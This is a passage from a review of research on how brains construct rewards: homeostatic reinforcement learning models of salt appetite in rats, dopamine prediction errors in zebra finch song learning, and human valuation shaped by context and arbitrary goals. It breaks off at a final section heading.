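Suppose an animal is 20 units below its setpoint and can reach it by two routes. The first passes through 10 below, while the second falls to 30 below before reaching the setpoint. The first route earns 300 and then 100, and the second earns −500 and then 900. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 390 and 310, so the animal prefers the first, safer route. Without discounting, both routes total 400, and the animal has no reason to avoid the dangerous one. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals discount future rewards.

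The proof also provides a meta reward function, by which a reward is good if pursuing it keeps the body near its setpoints. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that survival is a means to reproduction, and that animals sometimes sacrifice their own survival for their young. They suggest that evolution shaped the setpoints and exponents. Their formula covers only rewards that correspond to a quantity the body regulates. They leave company and novelty to future work.

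*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) adds a drive function to a standard reinforcement learning agent to model how taste and sodium need combine. The drive function explains why salt should become rewarding once a sodium-depleted rat tastes it. By itself, it does not explain why the rat approaches the lever before tasting the salt, because if the learner has cached a single value for the lever, that value is still −0.9.

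### A separate value for each kind of reward

The Reward Bases model of Millidge and colleagues avoids this problem, because it caches a separate value for each kind of reward and weights these values by current need only when it evaluates something. Each value Vᵢ has its own prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next state) − Vᵢ(present state)

In the salt experiment, r for salt is the amount of salt that arrives, whether or not the rat likes it. If the salt water contains 1 unit, the salt lever has a salt value of 0.9. During training the weight on salt is −1, so the lever is worth −0.9. If depletion changes the weight to +1, the lever is worth +0.9 the next time it appears. The other two levers have a salt value of zero, so their worth doesn't change. The learner can revalue the salt lever using only the total amount of salt it expects, without remembering that salt comes next.

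Millidge and colleagues suggest that the weight could be proportional to the setpoint minus the present level. It would then be positive when the body has too little salt and negative when it has too much, even in an animal that had never been short of salt before. This is close to what the drive formula gives. If drive is the squared deviation from the setpoint, an animal d units below its setpoint that gains K units receives a reward of 2dK − K². For small K, this is roughly the weight 2d times the quantity K. This approximation leaves out K², the penalty for overshooting, so a learner that used only the weight would prefer a huge dose of salt to a moderate one.

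Millidge and colleagues simulated the experiment with a salt weight of −1 in training and +0.5 in the test. They chose 0.5 to match how much the rats approached the lever. The simulation shows that the method can reverse a preference at once, but it doesn't predict the size of the reversal.

If the brain learns separate values for different kinds of reward, different dopamine neurons might carry the prediction errors for each kind. Millidge and colleagues looked for this in existing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey. The monkey saw five pictures, each of which predicted a certain amount of juice or banana. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the response depended on the type of reward as well as on how much the monkey valued it. Randomly reassigning the labels "juice" and "banana" 1,000 times never produced as many such neurons. Neurons that responded strongly to the picture for the most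 juice were also no more likely than others to respond strongly to the picture for the most banana. They would have been more likely to do so if all the neurons sent the same signal.

This evidence is thin because it comes from only 19 neurons in one monkey. The experiment did not vary the monkey's needs, so the recordings cannot show whether the brain reweights its values when needs change. Most of the neurons also seemed to respond to a mixture of rewards, which counts against the simplest version of the model, in which each neuron responds to one kind of reward. Millidge and colleagues describe another version that learns correctly from mixed signals, and call for studies with more animals.

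They also modelled an experiment in which rats ate their fill of one of two foods. On the first trial afterwards, before the rats had received any more of that food, its lever triggered less dopamine release than the lever for the other food. This result is more direct evidence about the weights. The model reproduced it after the researchers fitted two weights to eight measurements, but other methods that revalue a cue immediately could also reproduce it.

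### Other ways to revalue the lever

Zhang and colleagues start from incentive salience, the quality that makes a cue attractive and draws an animal towards it. They distinguish this "wanting" from the pleasure of the reward. In their model, the stored value of a cue doesn't change with the state of the body. Instead, when the cue appears, the brain adjusts its effect using a factor κ that depends on that state. For most changes, such as hunger making food more attractive, κ multiplies the learned reward. Multiplying by a positive κ cannot make a negative value positive, so for salt they add log κ instead. With κ at 6, this adds about 1.8 and raises the lever's value from −0.9 to about 0.9.

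When there are several levers, adding a constant to their values can rank them differently than flipping the sign of the weight on salt. Suppose a lever for mildly salty water is worth −0.3 and one for very salty water −0.9. Changing the weight on salt from −1 to +1 gives 0.3 and 0.9, so the rat should now prefer the saltier water. Adding 1.8 to both values gives 1.5 and 0.9, so the rat should still prefer the milder water. Zhang and colleagues choose addition because they think the best item in a group usually stays the best when the whole group becomes good or bad. Robinson and Berridge used only one concentration of salt, so their experiment can't show which method rats use.

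A more serious difficulty is explaining how the brain knows which cue's value to adjust. A cached value of −0.9 could have come from salt, an electric shock or a bitter taste, but only the salt cue's value should rise when sodium runs low. Zhang and colleagues assume a separate κ for each appetite but don't explain how the brain matches each κ to its cues. Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped develop the κ model, later concluded that the model describes the change in value without explaining how the brain produces it.

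They argue instead that the rats had a simple internal model. The lever brought to mind the taste of salt, and the brain judged that taste by the body's current state. Remembering how much they had liked salt could not have helped, since they had always found it unpleasant. The rats needed to remember which taste the lever predicted separately from how much they had disliked that taste.

This kind of model-based planning can be simple. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment in which rats without a neocortex, the outer part of the brain that researchers often associate with planning, still revalued cues for salt. They suggest that a cue may activate some of the same sensory circuits as the outcome. Keramati and Gutkin describe a model-based version of their learner. It predicts which outcome will follow and uses the body's current state to calculate how much that outcome would reduce drive,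 so it too could revalue the lever immediately.

In some experiments, salt-depleted rats did not pursue actions that had previously produced salt until they had tasted it in that state. This could mean that Pavlovian cues engage a different mechanism from deliberate actions. Dayan and Berridge also mention Daw and colleagues' explanation that the planning system may assign salt a higher value during depletion, but with so much uncertainty that old habits still control behavior.

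The successor representation could revalue the lever too. Let T contain the probabilities of moving from each state to every other, and let r list the reward in each state. The values are then:

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = Mr, where M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

Each entry in M is the expected number of future visits to one state when starting from another, with later visits counting for less. I counts the learner's current visit. The learner can build M by temporal-difference learning. After each step, it moves its forecast for the state it left towards one visit to that state plus γ times its forecast for the state it reached.

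The lever's entry for salt is 0.9, as in the earlier two-state example, so the lever's value changes as soon as the reward for salt does. Millidge and colleagues show that each of their cached values equals M multiplied by one kind of reward, so Reward Bases is a compressed successor representation. In a 6 × 6 grid with three kinds of reward, Reward Bases stores 108 numbers, while the full successor representation stores 1,296. The two methods performed about equally well in their tests. The full representation is useful when rewards change in ways that no combination of the existing kinds can express.

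Reward Bases, a successor representation and a simple planner all predict that the rat will approach the lever immediately, so the salt experiment cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions would differ if the experimenter changed which lever led to salt, since only the planner could use that fact without further practice at the lever.

Keramati and Gutkin raise a different objection to methods that depend on present need. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, and a rat that repeatedly receives it after a cue learns to warm itself when the cue appears. The rat's temperature is still normal at that moment, so there is no present need to change κ. Reward Bases has the same problem if each weight depends only on the present deviation from a setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin's learner can acquire the response because it accounts for the deviations that will follow.

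### What is learned and what is innate

The rats had to learn that a particular lever came before salt. They had never been short of sodium, so their knowledge that salt is good for a depleted body must be innate. The brain needs a way to recognise the taste of salt, a signal for how much sodium the body has, and a rule that combines the two. Like Reward Bases, planning and successor representations need all three, because neither can work out the lever's new value without a new reward for salt. Steven Byrnes reads the experiment similarly, as an innate system that evaluates a learned prediction of salt.

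Whether the reward function changed depends on what counts as its input. If the input is only the salt water, the function changed, because the reward for salt water went from negative to positive within a day. If the input also includes the body's sodium level, the function stayed the same and produced a different reward because the rat's body had changed. Either way, the rats did not acquire a new kind of reward. Millidge and colleagues assume that salt is built into the set of rewards the brain tracks, alongside food and water. They think the brain may also learn to track new kinds, but their model doesn't include a way to learn them.

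## Zebra finches that learn what a good song is

A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult male, often his father, and then spends weeks learning to reproduce it. He can do this alone, with no food or praise for a good attempt. His reward therefore depends on a standard he learned from experience, whereas a rat's ability to recognise salt is innate. This makes birdsong probably the clearest case of an animal constructing a reward.

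### Memorising and practising

A male zebra finch memorises the song when he is about 20 to 40 days old and practises until he is about 90 days old, when his song becomes fixed (Gadagkar 2025, *Dopamine for performance evaluation*). His first attempts are a kind of babbling. The adult song repeats a fixed sequence of two to seven sounds, called syllables. One run through the sequence is called a motif. The neuroscientist Richard Mooney estimates that a young finch sings his song up to 10,000 times a day for about a month (Discover Magazine, *What Bird Brains Can Teach Us About Learning a New Skill*).

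According to *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation*, young zebra finches copy a live adult that they can interact with, but not a song from a loudspeaker. A live tutor's song triggers dopamine release in HVC, a brain region that helps produce song, but a recording does not. When researchers stimulated this dopamine pathway during playback, the young birds did learn from the loudspeaker. Dopamine therefore seems to help determine which song becomes the bird's standard, as well as guiding practice later.

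### From hearing to dopamine

Songbirds have a set of brain regions devoted to song. One of these regions, HVC, drives a motor region that produces the song. A second pathway reaches the same motor region through a loop that birds need for learning. This loop starts in Area X, a part of the basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum) involved in singing. Dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, send signals to Area X.

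These neurons get some of their information about how the song sounded from a high-level auditory region called AIV, which birds also need for song learning. In one experiment that Gadagkar reviews, researchers stimulated the connections from AIV to the dopamine neurons whenever a bird sang a syllable within a certain pitch range, and the bird shifted its pitch away from that range. Stimulating the connections from another region, the ventral pallidum, had the opposite effect. The two inputs probably change dopamine levels in opposite directions.

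Researchers can therefore trace a route from the bird's hearing to a signal that changes its song. They don't yet know where or how the brain stores the tutor's song, or exactly where it compares the bird's own song with that memory.

### Making birds hear mistakes

In *Dopamine Neurons Encode Performance Error in Singing Birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) made finches hear errors they had not sung. A computer recognised a chosen syllable as the bird sang it and, on half the renditions, played a 50-millisecond snippet of another syllable over it. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from dopamine neurons that project to Area X.

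The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more after an undistorted one, even though the undistorted syllable was just the bird's normal song. A prediction error explains both results. If an undistorted syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, and the computer distorts half of them, the bird should expect 0.5. An undistorted syllable then gives an error of +0.5 and a distorted one −0.5.

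Gadagkar and colleagues tested this explanation by distorting a second syllable only 20 per cent of the time. The expected quality of that syllable is 0.8, so a clean rendition should produce an error of only +0.2. The neurons did respond less to clean renditions of this syllable than to clean renditions of the first. The researchers call the signal a performance prediction error. It has the same form as the reward prediction error, but r is now the quality of the song and V is the quality the bird expects:

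δ = r − V

Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg (2018), in *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, tested whether the snippet was simply an unpleasant noise, in which case the neurons' response would have nothing to do with song quality. They used the same burst of sound in two ways. When it followed low-pitched versions of a syllable, all five birds raised their pitch to avoid it, by an average of about 9 hertz a day. When it followed landing on a particular perch, birds came to prefer that perch. A flashing light had the opposite effects, driving birds from a perch but leaving their song unchanged. Birds continued to prefer the noisy perch even while singing, so the burst was bad only as part of a song.

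Gadagkar describes a 2022 analysis by Duffy and colleagues of syllables that the computer had never distorted. Small natural variations in these syllables predicted how much the dopamine neurons fired up to 100 milliseconds later. This fits the idea that the neurons continuously evaluate the song, rather than the alternative that they had only learned when to expect a sound from the loudspeaker.

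There is also evidence that the signal causes learning. In 2018 two laboratories used light to stimulate dopamine fibres in Area X whenever an adult bird sang a syllable at certain pitches. The birds shifted the syllable towards those pitches, and shifted it away when the fibres were inhibited instead. One of these laboratories also destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to Area X in young birds, which then made poorer copies of their tutors' songs. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor in Area X stopped young birds' songs from improving while it was present.

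### Dopamine while a young bird learns

Distorting an adult's song is an artificial test. In 2025, two groups reported in *Nature* that they had recorded dopamine in young finches as they learned to sing. *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) followed 25 syllables in six males between 61 and 100 days old. The birds lived with their parents until about 47 days old, by which time they had normally memorised a song, and then lived alone. A sensor in Area X glowed when dopamine was present.

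The researchers took 124 acoustic measurements of each rendition and used them to calculate its distance from the bird's own adult version of the syllable. They then compared this distance with the average for roughly the previous ten renditions. For almost every syllable, dopamine rose about a quarter of a second after the start of renditions that were much closer to the adult version than recent ones, and fell after those that were much further away.

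A beginner's attempts are all far from the target, so it matters that each one is compared with the bird's recent attempts. Suppose an attempt's quality is minus its distance from the target. A young bird whose recent attempts average −10 sings one that scores −9, and an older bird whose recent attempts average −2 sings one that scores −3. The older bird's attempt is much better, but its prediction error is −1, while the young bird's is +1. A signal based only on distance from the target would rank a beginner's best attempts below an expert's mistakes.

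Kasdin and colleagues tested whether dopamine depends only on the current attempt or also on earlier ones. If V is a running average with a learning rate of 0.2, the previous attempt contributes 0.2 to the average, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. Dopamine should therefore rise with the quality of the current attempt and fall with the quality of recent ones, most strongly for the most recent. The recordings broadly followed this pattern, which fitted most syllables better than a signal based on the current attempt alone. However, the relationship was weak and explained, on average, only about 1 per cent of the variation in dopamine between attempts.

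The researchers also describe how a bird could use the signal. In their model, a learner adds random variation to its usual song and keeps the variations that turn out better than expected:

new usual song = old usual song + learning rate × δ × (this attempt − old usual song)

If a bird usually sings a note at 600 hertz and now sings it at 610, then with a learning rate of 0.15, an error of +1 moves its usual pitch to 601.5 hertz and an error of −1 moves it to 598.5.

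Dopamine should then predict how the song will change. In blocks of 150 consecutive renditions, Kasdin and colleagues found the direction in the space of sounds that was most strongly associated with dopamine. Over the next 600 renditions on the same day, the song tended to move in that direction. When the song changed direction sharply, dopamine correlated with the direction the song was about to take, but not with its previous direction. This would be surprising if dopamine only tracked improvements already under way.

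Kasdin and colleagues measured quality by distance from the bird's own adult song, so these results don't by themselves show that the tutor's song sets the standard. If dopamine steers learning, the adult song will resemble whatever dopamine reinforced, whether or not that came from the tutor. They also found three syllables in which a young bird was beginning to include a sound from its tutor's version. In all three, more dopamine followed renditions with the new sound than renditions without it. This links dopamine to the tutor's song more directly, but the sample is tiny.

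The study is also correlational. Kasdin and colleagues say that to show these natural dopamine signals cause learning, researchers would need to raise or lower dopamine after particular syllables while young birds are learning. An *Author Correction* reports that a file conversion cut off the peaks of some sound waves, affecting 15.9 per cent of the audio data. The researchers redid all their analyses with the original recordings, and their conclusions didn't change.

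Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, also found that dopamine in Area X follows the quality of each rendition as young birds learn. Inputs from the regions that produce song also raise dopamine there while the bird sings, by acting through acetylcholine, another chemical messenger. Young birds needed both chemicals to learn, but only dopamine tracked song quality. An *Author Correction* to this paper fixed two graph panels that had matched some duration and loudness values with the wrong dopamine recordings.

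The acetylcholine route may explain why the general level of dopamine in Area X rises when adult finches sing, even though the midbrain neurons that project there don't show a matching increase in firing (Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues, 2023, *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*). A rise in dopamine during singing therefore doesn't always mean the song was better than expected. Kasdin and colleagues subtracted each syllable's average dopamine response before comparing good and bad renditions.

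Dopamine also seems to do more than evaluate syllables. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) recorded dopamine in five young males and found that its peak moved from near the end of the motif to the beginning as the song matured. This resembles how the dopamine response in Schultz and colleagues' monkeys shifted from the juice to the light. The change in the finches would make sense if finishing a motif is rewarding and its beginning comes to predict that reward.

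Xiao and Roberts then briefly suppressed dopamine release in Area X while 17 adults sang. Songs deteriorated in seven of ten birds when the suppression came near the start or end of the motif, compared with one of seven when it came in the middle. The damage often grew worse after the suppression stopped, and some birds lost almost all the syllables they had learned. Boosting dopamine near the start or end of the motif had no consistent effect in five other birds. An error signal that nudges the song towards better renditions doesn't readily explain these results. Xiao and Roberts suggest that dopamine at the start of a motif helps preserve the whole sequence.

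### A circuit that learns to cancel the tutor's song

These findings leave open how a memory of a song becomes a reward. In *Correctness is its own reward*, Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) propose that a single circuit both stores the tutor's song and compares the bird's own singing with it. As a young bird listens to its tutor, an auditory circuit learns to cancel the sound. Later, when the bird sings a good copy, the circuit cancels that too and stays fairly quiet. If the song is wrong, some activity remains, which is the error signal.

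Suppose that at one moment the tutor's song excites two neurons by 3 and 1 units. Learning adds inputs of −3 and −1, so a perfect copy of the song leaves both neurons at 0. A wrong note that excites the neurons by 2 and 2 leaves them at −1 and +1. This pattern shows both that the note was wrong and how it was wrong. If the bird cannot hear itself, only the learned inputs of −3 and −1 remain, which form an inverted copy of the missing sound.

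The circuit must cancel a different sound at each moment, so it needs a signal that tracks how far the song has progressed. Gong and colleagues assume that this signal comes from HVC, where neurons fire in a fixed sequence during singing. For the circuit to learn before the bird can sing, HVC neurons must also fire in sequence while the bird listens to its tutor. Experiments have found neurons in young birds' HVC that respond to the tutor's song, and this response disappears in adults. The model still worked when the sequence was irregular at first and gradually became precise.

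The researchers simulated four circuits that differed in which connections changed during learning. A Hebbian connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together, and an anti-Hebbian connection grows weaker. The first circuit contained only excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active, and its connections from HVC were anti-Hebbian. The other three also had inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less active. The second circuit had anti-Hebbian connections from HVC, and the third had them among its excitatory neurons. The fourth had Hebbian connections in both directions between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, so a familiar sound triggered the inhibition needed to cancel its effect.

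After training the circuits on recordings of real finch songs, Gong and colleagues turned off learning and tested the circuits with correct songs, songs with a burst of noise, and silence. They compared the results with recordings from an auditory region in adult finches that heard noise over their song and later lost their hearing. In the birds, most neurons' activity changed little, but a few neurons became much more active.

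The researchers also tested whether the leftover activity could teach a song. They built a simple agent that produced each syllable by mixing a set of basic sound patterns. Its reward was minus ten times the average activity of the circuit's excitatory neurons:

r = −10 × average activity

For each syllable, the agent kept an estimate V of the reward it expected, and it used the error r − V to adjust its mixture in much the same way as in Kasdin and colleagues' model. No one gave the agent a score for how closely it matched the tutor. Its learning levelled off within 2,500 trials. The table summarises the results:

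| Neurons in the circuit | Connections that learn | Matches the birds' responses to | Syllables the agent copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitatory only | From HVC | Noise | All |
| Excitatory and inhibitory | From HVC | Noise and deafness, if HVC input is dense and regular | All |
| Excitatory and inhibitory | Among excitatory neurons | Noise | Some |
| Excitatory and inhibitory | Between excitatory and inhibitory neurons | Noise and deafness | All |

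The circuits that learned through connections from HVC worked less well when those connections were sparse, as they are in real birds, because there were too few to store an inverted copy of the song. In the third circuit, individual neurons responded to errors but their average activity hardly changed, so the agent received a poor reward signal. The fourth circuit fitted the recordings best and also worked with sparse connections from HVC.

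This fourth circuit learned in two stages. It first became more sensitive, so that its activity rose more steeply as a sound moved away from the one that activated it least. More slowly, the sound that activated it least came to match the tutor's song. When Gong and colleagues removed the connection patterns behind the first stage, the circuit distinguished poorly between good and bad songs. When they removed the memory of the tutor's song from the second stage, the sound that activated the circuit least shifted towards silence. A useful reward therefore needs the second stage, because a bird with only the first would get its best scores for making little or no sound.

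The model shows that a fairly simple circuit could construct a reward from experience, but not that finches have such a circuit. The model is about learning in young birds, yet the recordings used to choose between the circuits came from adults. It also simplifies hearing, ignores variation within syllables, and leaves out the timing of individual nerve impulses. The agent's task was easier than a bird's because the agent combined ready-made sound patterns and did not have to control muscles. Gong and colleagues predict that connections between excitatory and local inhibitory neurons change as a young bird memorises its tutor's song, which experiments could test.

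### When a female arrives

An adult male zebra finch practises alone but also sings to attract females, and what counts as a good outcome may differ between the two situations. Roeser and colleagues measured dopamine in adult males in both. They again distorted one syllable on half of its renditions, and calculated an error score from the difference in dopamine after distorted and clean renditions, relative to its normal fluctuations. The average score in Area X fell from 7.4 when the males sang alone to 3.4 when they sang to a female.

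The female's calls began to trigger dopamine responses in Area X instead. The response averaged 4.5 when she called during the male's song, compared with 1.9 when he was not singing. Recorded calls, knocks and bursts of distorted sound produced no reliable response during his song, so an unexpected noise was not enough to trigger one.

Some of the males were also thirsty and had learned that a light meant water was available. They collected the water about 78 per cent of the time when they were alone and quiet, and least often when they were singing to a female. Their dopamine responses to the light also shrank during courtship. Dopamine signals related to water appeared in Area X and in a neighbouring part of the striatum outside the song system, but the responses to song errors and to the timing of the female's calls were largely confined to Area X.

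This can be described as a change of weights, as in the models of salt appetite. During courtship, song quality and water would count for less and the female's response would count for more. The weights would have to depend on the social situation, since a bird does not become less thirsty when a female appears. Roeser and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but suggest that the hypothalamus and related systems may set priorities that affect responses throughout the brain, including auditory responses during singing. If the auditory regions respond less to the distortion, the error signal could shrink before the brain computes any reward. It is also unclear whether the dopamine that follows a female's call changes how the male sings later.

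### How much of the reward is learned

A finch inherits much of what it needs to construct this reward. It is ready to memorise a song at a particular age, prefers a live tutor, and has brain regions specialised for singing. It also seems to have an innate rule that sounding like the memorised song is good. So, as with salt, one could say that the reward function stays the same and only its input changes. Here the input is the memory of the song instead of the body's sodium level. But the finch learns more than the rat, because its target depends on which song its tutor sang.

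Solitary practice doesn't test whether that target is worth copying. If a young male memorises a poor song, his dopamine signals should still reward him for reproducing it accurately. He only finds out how useful the song is later, when he sings to females, so reproductive success is the likely meta reward function. Learning from a father offers some protection against memorising a poor song, because the father has already found a mate with his. Practice may be less solitary outside the laboratory. Gadagkar cites recent studies suggesting that young males make better copies when they get feedback from females.

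The evidence also doesn't show that a finch can use this mechanism for anything except song. Murdoch and colleagues found that the same sound had opposite effects on singing and on the choice of a perch, and they argue that having separate reward signals for separate skills keeps a bird from reinforcing the wrong behaviour. For example, a young bird that sings an unusually good note while sitting near a predator should learn the note without learning to like the perch. Kasdin and colleagues suggest that people may learn speech and music in a similar way, since birds and mammals share much of the underlying circuitry. But a person can also take up an arbitrary goal as soon as someone explains it, whereas a finch needs weeks to acquire one kind of target.

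## People who learn from relative payoffs and arbitrary goals

People can change what counts as a good outcome far faster than finches can. In some experiments, how rewarding it is to win 50 points depends on what else a person could have won. In others, people learn from a meaningless picture a few seconds after an experimenter labels it a goal.

### Mistakes after a change of context

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) asked 60 people to learn which symbol to choose in each of four fixed pairs. In one pair, the better symbol won €1 on 75 per cent of trials and the worse one on 25 per cent. Another pair had the same odds, but the prize was 10 cents. In the other two pairs, participants could only lose money (€1 or 10 cents), and the better symbol lost less often.

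Participants then chose between symbols from different pairs, without seeing the results. The better 10-cent symbol was worth 7.5 cents per choice on average, while the worse €1 symbol was worth 25 cents. Yet over the whole test, participants chose the 10-cent symbol 71 per cent of the times it appeared and the €1 symbol only 41 per cent. They also chose the 10-cent symbol more often when the two appeared together. Participants also chose a symbol that usually avoided a 10-cent loss more often than one that occasionally won 10 cents, although the first lost them 2.5 cents per choice on average and the second earned them 2.5 cents.

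In a later study by Bavard and other colleagues, 800 people each did one of eight versions of a similar task for prizes of 10 points or 1 point. Molinaro and Collins re-analysed the results in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*. In the crucial comparison, one symbol was worth 2.5 points on average and the other 0.75. Participants chose the more valuable symbol only 42 per cent of the time, less often than if they had guessed.

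A learner that stored each symbol's average payoff would not make these mistakes. Bavard and colleagues found that the best-fitting model rescales each payoff when it arrives, before the learner updates its estimate, and then blends the result with the true payoff. The context therefore changes r in the equation for the prediction error. This model fitted better than one in which €1 feels less than ten times as good as 10 cents, and one in which people store the true payoffs and rescale them only when they choose. The rescaling developed gradually during learning and was stronger in people who better understood how the task was organised.

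### Range adaptation

According to one theory, called range adaptation, people judge a payoff by where it falls between the worst and best payoffs in its context:

r′ = (r − lowest payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

In the study with 800 people, rescaling turns a prize of 10 points into 1 in a pair that gives 10 or 0, and leaves a prize of 1 point at 1 in a pair that gives 1 or 0. A symbol that wins 10 points a quarter of the time therefore has an average rescaled payoff of 0.25, while one that wins 1 point three-quarters of the time averages 0.75, so the learner prefers the second symbol.

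Rescaling helps while the options stay in their original context, and causes problems only when an option moves to a new one. Neurons can fire only so fast, so a brain that spread its responses over every possible payoff would barely distinguish between small ones. With rescaling, a learner gets as clear a signal from 1 point in a poor context as from 10 points in a rich one. The 800 participants chose the better symbol 67 per cent of the time in the poor pairs and 71 per cent in the rich ones.

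Many researchers have favoured a different formula, divisive normalization, which divides each payoff by the sum of all the payoffs on offer. Bavard and Palminteri (2023) tested the two formulas against each other in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*. If one symbol pays 86 points and another pays 14, dividing by the sum turns 86 into 0.86. Adding a third symbol that pays 50 lowers this to 0.57. Under range adaptation, 86 becomes 1 in both cases, because the lowest and highest payoffs haven't changed.

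In Bavard and Palminteri's first experiment, 50 people learned about sets of two or three symbols and then chose between symbols from different sets. They chose the best symbol from a set of three slightly more often than an equally good symbol from a set of two, whereas divisive normalization predicts that it should seem less attractive. Across eight experiments with 500 people in total, the results consistently counted against divisive normalization.

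Range adaptation didn't fit perfectly either. Participants chose a best symbol worth 86 points more often than a best symbol worth 50, though range adaptation should have rescaled both to 1. They also undervalued middle options. In a set that paid 14, 50 and 86, the middle payoff was exactly halfway between the others, but participants later chose that symbol almost as rarely as the worst one. The same thing happened when the researchers forced them to try every symbol, so they weren't undervaluing it simply because they had ignored it. Bavard and Palminteri suggest that people rescale payoffs along a curve rather than a straight line, so that middling payoffs count for less than the formula implies.

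### An extra reward for getting the best outcome

Molinaro and Collins propose a simpler explanation in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*. They suggest that people don't rescale the payoff but add an internal reward for reaching a goal, which in these tasks is to get the best outcome on offer:

r = ω × g + (1 − ω) × payoff

Here g is 1 if the person got the best available outcome and 0 otherwise. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much this success counts compared with the payoff. The model puts both on the same scale, so reaching the goal is worth as much as the largest payoff.

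The table applies both models to two of Bavard and Palminteri's sets, with ω at 0.5 and 86 points counting as a payoff of 1:

| Set | Points | Range adaptation | Payoff plus goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 14 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Narrow | 32 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Narrow | 50 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Wide | 14 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Wide | 50 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Wide | 86 | 1 | 1.00 |

The goal reward accounts for both results that range adaptation missed. The middle symbol in each set ends up worth little more than the worst, because neither earns the goal reward. The best symbol in the wide set is worth more than the best in the narrow set, because the points still add to its value. The model also reproduces the effect of context, since 50 points are worth 0.79 in one set and 0.29 in the other. Molinaro and Collins showed this with simulations because they did not have the participants' individual choices from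 that experiment.

They fit both models to three other data sets, from 935 people in total, with mixed results. The goal-reward model best described more people than range adaptation did in the 800-person study (34 against 19 per cent) and in a study that included people with schizophrenia (50 against 39 per cent). Range adaptation best described slightly more people in the 60-person study (52 against 45 per cent). The models make similar predictions in most such tasks. When people choose between two options that can each produce the same two outcomes, a version of the goal-reward model is mathematically identical to the blend of rescaled and true payoffs that Bavard and colleagues used in 2018.

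Molinaro and Collins therefore designed an experiment in which the predictions differ. Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols. Each set had a low symbol worth about 14 points, a middle one worth about 50 and a high one worth about 86. The sets differed only in how often certain symbols appeared together:

| Symbols on offer | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high | 20 trials | 20 trials |
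| Low and high | 20 trials | 20 trials |
| Low and middle | 20 trials | Never |
| Middle and high | Never | 20 trials |

Range adaptation gives the middle symbol in each set a value of 0.5, because both sets run from 14 to 86. But the middle symbol in Set 1 was the best one available on half the trials where it appeared, while the middle symbol in Set 2 never was. If people get an extra reward for the best available outcome, they should prefer the middle symbol from Set 1.

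When the two middle symbols appeared together, participants chose the one from Set 1 on 76 per cent of trials. They estimated that the Set 1 symbol paid about 56 points and the Set 2 symbol about 39, though they had seen both pay about 50. The goal-reward model best described 83 per cent of participants, and the range-adaptation model 9 per cent. Molinaro and Collins had preregistered their predictions, and a second group of 55 people produced the same results.

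This test depends on what people treat as the context. If they treat each pair as its own context, range adaptation gives the middle symbol a value of 1 beside the low symbol and 0 beside the high one, and so predicts the same preference. To make people less likely to treat the pairs separately, Molinaro and Collins repeated the experiment with another 50 people and left the third symbol and its payoff on the screen even when participants couldn't choose it. The preference remained. Participants could still have ignored the symbol when they couldn't choose it, so the result weakens this alternative explanation but doesn't rule it out.

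People might instead value an outcome by its rank among the outcomes in its context, as Hayes and Wedell have proposed, or they might both rescale payoffs and reward themselves for reaching a goal. Participants probably had other goals too, such as finishing quickly.

The goal-reward model helps explain why conditions that make learning easier can lead to worse choices later. In the 800-person study, the estimated weight on the goal reward was 0.60 when participants saw the results of both symbols and 0.53 when they saw only the result of their own choice. Seeing both results makes it easier for people to tell whether they got the best outcome, but it also teaches them to value symbols that did well only because the alternatives were poor.

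### Pictures that become goals in seconds

Participants in these experiments learned from money or points, which they already valued. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, tested whether people could also learn from an outcome they had never valued before. They scanned the brains of 32 healthy volunteers, who learned by trial and error which choices usually led to good outcomes. A good outcome was sometimes a point and sometimes a fractal, an intricate abstract pattern that the volunteer had just seen for the first time, labeled as the goal.

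The goal image changed on every trial, so any value each image had must have come from a single instruction. If the same image had stayed the goal throughout, it could gradually have become a secondary reward, as money does.

The volunteers learned from the goal images, though less well than from points. Brain circuits associated with dopamine also responded to the images similarly to how they responded to points. The evidence was weaker in the dorsomedial striatum, where the prediction-error signal after goal images was not statistically significant. However, a comparison across the whole brain found no difference between the two kinds of outcome.

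The prefrontal cortex seems to help give the images their value. When it was more active as volunteers took in the goal, the later reward signals were more reliable. *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, an early version of the paper by McDougle and colleagues, also reports that activity in the prefrontal cortex was more closely correlated with activity in the striatum, midbrain and hippocampus when volunteers learned from goals. Volunteers who learned better from goals tended to do better on a separate test of executive function, the abilities people use to hold information in mind and control their attention.

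These findings are correlations, and the scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine. They support the idea that the brain treats a newly labelled image much like a familiar reward, but researchers disagree about whether the image is a reward or only a learned predictor of one.

### Why goal images teach less well than points

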